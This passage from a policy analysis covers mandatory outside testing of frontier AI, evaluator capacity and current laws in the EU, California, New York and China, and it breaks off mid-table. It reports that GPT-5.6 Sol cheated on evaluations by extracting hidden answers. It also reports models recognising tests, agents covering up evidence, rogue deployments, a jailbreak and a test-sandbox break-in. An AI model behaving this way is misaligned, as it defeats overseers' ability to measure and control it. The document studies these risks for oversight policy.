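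### Disclosing, testing and passing

People who want "mandatory testing" may have very different rules in mind:

| Duty | What the developer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish its safety policy, tests and serious incidents | Release a system that no outsider has tested |
| Test | Let qualified outsiders test the system before release | Release the system despite bad results |
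| Pass | Meet a set standard before release | Release any system that meets the standard, even if the standard is poor |

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, most closely resembles a disclosure law. According to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but can choose whether to use outside testers.

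OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows what a duty to test might change. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the model's safeguards, and that OpenAI had no obligation to follow its advice. A duty to test would have required OpenAI to give UK AISI, or another qualified tester, enough time with the final version, though OpenAI could still have released the model after a bad result.

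A duty to respond to test findings would be a useful compromise between requiring only a test and requiring a pass. The developer would have to state what it had done about each serious finding, or why it had done nothing, and let the tester check any repair. No one would have to set a passing score. The economic arguments above support this duty fairly directly, because a test prevents no harm if the developer ignores the results. A duty to pass is harder to justify now, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed its thresholds.

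In the first AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues called disclosure a "key first step" and suggested four measures that policymakers could add:

- structured bug bounties that pay outsiders to find weaknesses in agents;
- systematic testing of agents, which public bodies and academic laboratories would coordinate;
- official indexes of agents, which regulators or standards bodies would maintain;
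- links between those indexes and registries of AI models, with common safety tests and a single system for reporting.

These proposals would be relatively easy on small developers, because public bodies and universities would organise much of the testing. In the invented example, taxpayers would pay the $2 million, which is reasonable if people outside the company receive most of the $10 million benefit. The disadvantage is that university laboratories can't see unreleased versions or internal incident records unless the company agrees or the law requires it, although they can test released agents without the company's help.

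### Cost, delay and weak evidence

A $2 million test is a small expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt the twelve-person start-up with the travel agent. It would also be poor value for the start-up. If the agent's worst likely fault would do $2 million of harm, a test with a 5% chance of catching it is worth at most $100,000. Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for frontier developers. But exempting every small company would go too far, since a small team can build a dangerous agent on a powerful rented model. A rule based on what the system can do and access would be harder to write but would fit the risk better.

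Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can modify the models and add their own safeguards. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models allow independent scrutiny. Testing before release reveals less about a model that customers will change, but finding serious faults by then is also more important because the developer can't recall published weights.

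Delay harms the public as well as the developer. In the example, society gains $8 million from the test, so the test would do more harm than good if the delay deprived users of more than $8 million in benefits. This is a serious objection to a long review at the end of development, especially for a useful product with millions of customers. Outsiders could avoid much of the delay by testing earlier versions during development, though they would still need some time with the final one.

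Others object that governments would be regulating before they know which tests predict harm. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, used to favour "muddling through", in which governments respond to each new generation of AI as it appears. He still likes the idea, but wrote in September 2026 that governments no longer have enough time between surprises and should empower outside overseers. Outside oversight would also produce some of the evidence that opponents want to wait for. It is easier to defend if lawmakers begin with access and reporting requirements, which they can revise more easily than a ban on systems that fail a particular test.

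A requirement could also make testing worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California legislature, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing done only for show. Both effects are plausible. A law requiring only a certificate would probably encourage minimal work, while one requiring real access for evaluators and publication of their findings would make minimal work harder to hide.

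### The complaint that evaluations help developers

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence, criticises outside evaluation for putting the burden of proof on the public. The adviser writes that most leading experts accept that AI poses a risk of human extinction, but disagree about how likely it is, when human-level AI will arrive and how to make it safe. Given that uncertainty, the adviser argues, companies should have to prove that their research is safe before continuing, whereas evaluators let them continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. UK AISI says that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe, so a model that no evaluator has found dangerous may still be dangerous.

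The adviser also argues that evaluations matter only if a law makes companies act on the results, and that they take money and attention from campaigns for such a law. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and many of their staff have worked for those companies.

Commenters on the essay replied that outside evaluators make regulation easier to pass, because lawmakers can require companies to work with existing organisations instead of having to create new ones. One commenter compared this with American drug law. Companies could once sell almost any medicine, and the government gradually added powers until companies had to prove that their products were safe and effective. The same commenter pointed to existing AI laws in the European Union, California and elsewhere, and said evaluators had helped get some of them passed.

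The essay is most persuasive as a criticism of voluntary evaluation, because a company can cite outside testers to reassure the public while ignoring what they find. That criticism would be weaker if companies had to respond to the findings. Requiring them to pass the evaluation could also put the burden of proof on them, if the standard required them to show that their systems were safe. Neither requirement would satisfy someone who believes that nobody yet knows how to show that the most powerful systems are safe, which is a reason to support a pause.

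### Public and expert opinion

In spring 2026, about three out of four Californians said that the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. This result comes from only one state, which is home to many AI companies, and support might be lower if people had to weigh testing against slower releases or higher prices. People who want mandatory testing also may not want outsiders to do it or think that the government should be able to block a release.

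The evidence on expert opinion consists mainly of signatures. More than 200 people eventually signed the September 2026 open letter on standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations. The idea therefore has serious support, but signatures can't show what share of experts agree, because people who disagree with a letter don't sign it. Someone can also support good standards for evaluators while opposing a law that requires companies to hire them.

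## Are the tests and the evaluators ready to carry a legal requirement?

Today's tests and evaluators could support a law requiring frontier developers to let outsiders test their systems and to respond to the findings, but not one requiring an outsider to certify every new model or agent as safe. Testers can often prove that a system is dangerous but rarely that it isn't. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and the hardest tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. The specialist testing organisations are also small, although their funding has grown quickly.

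### Proving that an ability is absent

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the tester may have used the wrong instructions, tools or budget.

Chance is part of the problem. If a tester sees no successes in *n* attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model gets six attempts at each task. If all six fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%, and even after 100 failures it could be about 3%. To show that an agent does something disastrous less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a disaster. METR's overall estimates are less vulnerable to luck because they combine results from over a hundred tasks.

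Extra attempts don't help if the set-up is poor, so evaluators also work on drawing out everything a model can do. METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, then run the model on a separate, larger set. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses extra training and tries to defeat the model's safeguards. Like METR, it keeps practice and test tasks separate, because tuning a model on the test itself would exaggerate its abilities. Even so, before it was renamed in February 2025, the institute wrote that it was far from being able to claim it had reached the limit of what a determined attacker could get from a model.

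A low score in one area is also weak evidence of low ability in another. In notes on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that models' time horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how much evidence it takes to argue that a danger is absent. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that AI agents inside those companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. The evidence for the second claim included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, non-public information from the companies and public reports of what agents had achieved in practice. METR expected more robust rogue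 deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this conclusion was temporary.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models suspect that they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in Apollo Research's experiment. This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that declines to do something harmful may have done so only because it noticed the test. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that breaks into the target computer has shown that it can do so even if it knows it is being tested.

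In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that the average effects were small. But when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer reveal this and that researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem.

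When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model reasoned about the test environment, and METR also knew of cases in which it had cheated or concealed misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR's staff, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. They said they could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, since it might have learned to evade detection. A law that set a pass mark for observed misbehaviour could therefore reward a developer whose model had become better at hiding it.

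Evaluators have two main responses, and neither is complete. One is to read the model's written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR found that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so concealing a complicated plan would be difficult. Recognising a tester is probably much easier, which may be why models no longer mention it in their written reasoning.

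Evaluators can also study what models do outside tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because samples of ordinary use are the best evidence of what models already do, and staged tests can explore situations that haven't occurred yet. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and more to incidents that companies had reported.

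### Running out of hard tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by plotting its success rate against how long each task takes a skilled person, fitting a curve, and finding the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The method depends on having enough tasks that the model fails. Once the model completes most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate substantially.

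METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this wide interval made it impossible to tell whether progress had really accelerated. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its published chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

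Cheating makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how its staff treated these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
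|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its staff still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, basing this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators have to rely more on the developer when they have no working test of their own.

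The obvious solution is harder tasks, which METR introduced in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

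Tasks like these bring back some of the failures that the method needs, but they are expensive. A person has to judge whether a research idea is any good, whereas software can check whether a program works. Long tasks are also slow to calibrate. If METR wanted one skilled person to complete each of 100 tasks lasting 160 hours, it would have to pay for 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. For some tasks it already relies on experts' estimates instead.

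The shortage of hard tasks is a smaller obstacle to regulation than it appears. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, an estimate of "at least 16 hours" would be enough. A regulator would need harder tasks only to learn how far above the threshold a model was, or to confirm that it was below a much higher one. Most AI agents don't raise the problem. A start-up selling an AI travel agent needs to know whether it will spend money without approval, and testers won't soon run out of ways to check that.

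### How a passed test can mislead

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most consequential ways a system causes harm, or the harms that affect people most, and could even protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

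The CDT paper does not oppose outside assessment, but it warns that a certificate conveys more than the test behind it. A buyer who sees that an agent has passed an audit may not ask which version the auditor had, which failures they looked for or whether the agent's tools were connected. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, also warned of a false sense of security. It said that assurance is only as good as the skill and diligence of the people who assess the evidence, and can easily become a rubber stamp.

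A useful test can still leave a buyer worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of every 100 agents have a serious flaw, and that a test catches half of those and never fails a sound agent. Ninety agents pass, and 10 of them (11%) have the flaw, down from 20% before testing. But if the certificate persuades the buyer to connect the agent to records, and this doubles the loss from a failure, the expected loss rises, because 11% of the doubled loss is more than 20% of the original. A test that caught 90% of flawed agents would cut the share of flawed agents among those that pass to about 2%, leaving the buyer much better off even with the extra access.

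OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how the version tested can matter. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert effort, according to Transformer. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards. A statement that a government institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release would be true, but a reader could easily take it as approval of the released product.

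METR tries to prevent this kind of misreading. Its staff wrote that the public shouldn't interpret the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. They also said that OpenAI's review did not change their conclusions. A law could require such disclaimers, along with the stated conditions and expiry dates that Brundage and colleagues propose, and this would add very little burden.

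### How many evaluators there are

Outside evaluation has recently attracted much more money. METR's donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, whereas it received $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project alone, more than the total contributions METR reported for the year. Vals AI, which tests how models perform in particular industries, raised $40 million in August and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30.

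Evaluators still have few staff, and some of their funding is modest. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, some of whom work on operations or policy. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations of how models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier shown that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced the model's compliance rate on those topics by over 50 percentage points.

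Published accounts give a rough idea of the time an evaluation takes:

| Evaluation | Time or effort |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's lightest tier: automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and a report |
| UK AISI's standard tier: some manual work by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| UK AISI's most thorough tier: full expert red-teaming | Several weeks |
| METR's time horizon for one model | About 1,000 runs, and at least 1–2 weeks |
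| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | One person for three weeks |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October |

The tiers come from UK AISI's early plans and may have changed. The last row is from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

These figures allow an estimate of how many testers a law would need. If testing an agent takes two people two weeks and must be repeated every quarter, the 30 agents in the 2025 agent index would require 480 person-weeks a year, or about ten full-time testers. Testing all 600 products in the directory that the index's researchers consulted would require about 200. If six people spent 11 weeks each year on a deep review of each of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the reviews would require about 13 full-time people.

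These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the field could soon cover the leading developers and best-known agents, though not the whole market. They also don't account for specialisation. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Thirteen people could hardly include experts in training, security, biology and monitoring for nine companies at once, so more people would be needed.

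METR already can't keep up with voluntary testing. Between February and early May 2026 it added seven new models to its time-horizon chart, but in early August it still listed the recent models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured. It says it may skip some releases because of limited capacity.

Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of evaluators, because new ones need experience that few people have. Budgets also understate the cost of testing, because they leave out the free tokens that AI companies give METR. A law that banned such gifts to protect evaluators' independence would have to provide another source of tokens.

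### The risks of testing

Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. A test of hacking skill needs a realistic target and a model that will attack it, often one with reduced safeguards. If the barrier around the test has a fault, the attack can reach real systems. The Hugging Face break-in began in this kind of test.

This can happen without any intent to harm, because an agent that is only trying to get a better score has no particular reason to stay within the test if information on someone else's server would help.

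One precaution is for evaluators to attack only systems they own. The open-ended challenges for the Frontier Risk Report included hacking METR's own infrastructure, so a successful attack would not have harmed outsiders. Evaluators also need reliable records of what agents did. According to a post listed in METR's *Updates* in October, developers should protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as their most critical security systems, because agents have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

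Evaluators can also be the targets of theft and attacks. Someone stole a key that gave access to METR's accounts with public AI models, and in early May 2026, attackers began a sustained campaign against its systems. METR believes that neither the thief nor the attackers obtained sensitive information. METR (2026) says that after the theft it tightened its rules on using METR credentials and data on outside devices, required a security review before researchers put applications online, improved its monitoring and added alerts for unusual spending.

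A legal requirement would increase these risks, since more organisations would have access to unreleased models or unpublished methods for defeating safeguards. A law could reduce the risks by setting security standards for evaluators and requiring the most dangerous tests to run on computers that the developer or a government institute controls. Small evaluators would find high standards expensive, and some might have to give up this work.

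### What a law could ask for now

Lawmakers could match the testing to the risk. UK AISI planned to start with quick automated tests and do the expensive work only if these gave worrying results. A law could likewise require a short test for a scheduling assistant and a long one for an agent that can move money. This approach fails if the quick test misses too much. UK AISI wrote that it was still unclear when a lower tier of testing would wrongly suggest that a model was safe, so regulators would need to give the full test to a random sample of the systems that passed the quick one.

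They could also require reviews of companies instead of individual models. METR thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess the risk of misalignment than tests of a single model at release. The amount of work would then depend mainly on the number of frontier developers, which is small, rather than on how often they release something. Buyers of an agent would still want tests of the product itself.

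Shared tools would reduce the cost for everyone. UK AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and METR has released a platform called Hawk that at least one government unit uses. Test questions are harder to share because a good score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. METR uses only providers that don't retain its private tasks. A regulator could publish the software, the scoring rules and a few example questions, and keep the rest secret.

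Government money could build up the supply of evaluators before a law creates the demand. Interface, a European think tank, wants the EU and its member states to fund outside assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider building up public testing bodies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans to develop the market. The need is urgent in the EU. Founders Pledge says that the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for, and that non-profits have been helping to fill the gap. METR has a small contract to advise the office.

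A phased law could begin with access, disclosure and a duty to respond, all of which evaluators can support now. METR sees value in developing its methods without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship, which is a reason to keep the first rules simple. Lawmakers could add pass marks later, starting with narrow behaviours that a tester can check directly. For example, a rule that an agent must never make a payment without approval would be workable long before a general safety standard.

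## What do governments require now, and of whom?

As of December 2026, no government requires every AI developer to publish a safety policy or let outsiders test its systems. The European Union and California have laws for the developers of the largest models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. China requires tests, mostly for forbidden content, before a public AI service launches. These laws usually don't require a company that builds an agent on another company's model to bring in outside testers.

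### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation especially before a model's first release, but lets companies use either internal or outside testers.

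The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

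The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories with systemic-risk models must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release.

They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions:

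- **A comparable model.** The company can show that the new model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.
- **No available evaluator.** The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

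Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and the three Chinese companies were not on the list.

Mistral has signed the Code, but the public may not see the framework it promised at Seoul. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher compiling an index could therefore write "None found" for a company that complies fully.

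### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

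SB 53 requires a large developer to carry out the assessments its own framework promises and to summarise the results when it releases a model, but the law doesn't prescribe any tests itself. The developer must also state to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully report that none did.

The duty to follow the framework means a company can now be penalized for breaking its published policy. Before 2026, it risked mainly embarrassment. Companies can still weaken their policies, as Anthropic and others have done, provided they explain the change.

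SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law's definition includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider adding such incidents to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

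New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act lets developers decide whether to use outside testing.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate the people who assess AI companies, but neither requires a company to be assessed. The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organisation can charge the company it assesses a normal market fee, but can't accept payment that depends on the result.

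California originally had until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for these organisations. Newsom's order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The organisations must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but don't have to publish their findings on individual companies.

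A company that hires an auditor gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its system, the court must treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes it more important that the standards are good, because a weak audit could help a careless company defend itself.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether an AI travel agent can be tricked into spending money would probably not count, because no state law requires the agent to pass such a test.

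Registered auditors can't review their own work or have ties that would impair their judgment. Someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't join the audit. Auditors can't negotiate for a job at the company during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends unless the state adds a stricter rule. Brundage and colleagues wanted a waiting period both for company staff who become auditors and for auditors who join the company.

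The audit report must list anything within the agreed scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. This would help prevent the false reassurance a bare certificate can give. But the auditor isn't required to give the report to anyone but the company, so a customer may never see the list. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration and be referred to the attorney general.

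### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, and exclude research and internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before launch. Penalties include warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service.

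Regulators introduced a technical standard for these assessments in 2024. A provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The questions covered risks such as undermining the state, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Providers could test their own service or hire someone else to do it.

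This is closer to a duty to pass a test than anything in the American state laws. The phrase "testing before release" is a poor description on its own, because a chatbot could pass and still have dangerous hacking skills that nobody had measured.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it covers | Written policy | Testing before release | Outside tester | Penalty and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
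| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Makers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | Risk and testing documents, not necessarily public | Yes | Optional | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign and make such models | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | No separate fine; from August 2025 |
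| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Yes, public | Whatever the developer's own policy promises | Optional, but the developer must disclose any role | Up to $1 million per violation; January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | No | No | No duty to hire one | Loss of designation; criteria due May 2027 |
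| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state AI law | No | No | No duty to hire one | Removal from the register; January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, public | Whatever the developer's own policy promises | Optional | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Assessment filed with regulators | Yes, mainly for content | Optional | Warnings, correction orders or suspension; August 2023 |

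Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, which California and New York leave optional. How much the audits reveal will depend on how far auditors can look beyond the company's paperwork. Yearly audits are also a poor substitute for testing before release, because a company could launch several models between audits.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

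In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to stronger internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The agreement is voluntary, and a signatory that stopped complying would face no fine. The Accord may still have increased outside testing already. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its November contracts with outside evaluators to the Accord.

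The joint statement on independent evaluation, which nearly 30 countries support, doesn't bind companies either. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest companies to follow it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought it would be very hard to create an international framework before the United States had a domestic one.

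### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create that domestic framework, but it is still only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, in two tiers based on the previous three years:

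| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit compliance with it every year | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue threshold for the lower tier is much lower than California's $500 million a year, so the bill would cover a well-funded laboratory that had barely begun to sell anything. But the official in charge could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover a cheaper model that proved dangerous.

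The licensed organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree about a model that speeds up medical research but also makes cyberattacks easier. The bill would give assessors a reason to be strict, though the developer would still choose its assessor. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

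The bill would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injured anyone. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expected the original version to move California's, New York's and Illinois' frontier safety rules to the federal level. Trahan has since been rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte, to override only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

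Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation, so a strong AI bill would probably need considerable Republican support.

### What California's experts recommended

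California may move sooner. The four experts Newsom convened under his September order published recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also want the state to be able to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

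CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several narrower proposals:

- license auditors, and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise;
- consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors;
- cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees;
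- make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

Having the state assign auditors to AI companies would copy one part of the Gujarat experiment. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. State assignment would remove much of that pressure.

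None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, without waiting for new laws. He said the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

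Press reports describe claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and used unfair or deceptive business practices. The laws behind these claims are old and general, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. If the court agrees that they cover careless testing inside a laboratory, a prosecutor could use them against a developer of any size, for conduct long before a release.

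*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published. The court hasn't ruled on the claims, and a win for the state would directly bind only OpenAI.

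Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were misleading. This claim could discourage companies from making specific promises, since prosecutors would have fewer statements to cite against a company that promises little. SB 53 limits this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework, but smaller companies could decide that a vague policy carries the least legal risk.

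### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies each plan to release a product in March 2027. The first is a Californian frontier developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It trained its new model with 3 × 10^26 operations, sells it in Europe and has signed the EU Code. The second is the twelve-person start-up with the travel agent, which also has European customers. The third is a company in Singapore with $300 million in revenue, which trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and will let anyone download its weights.

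| | Frontier developer | Start-up | Singapore company |
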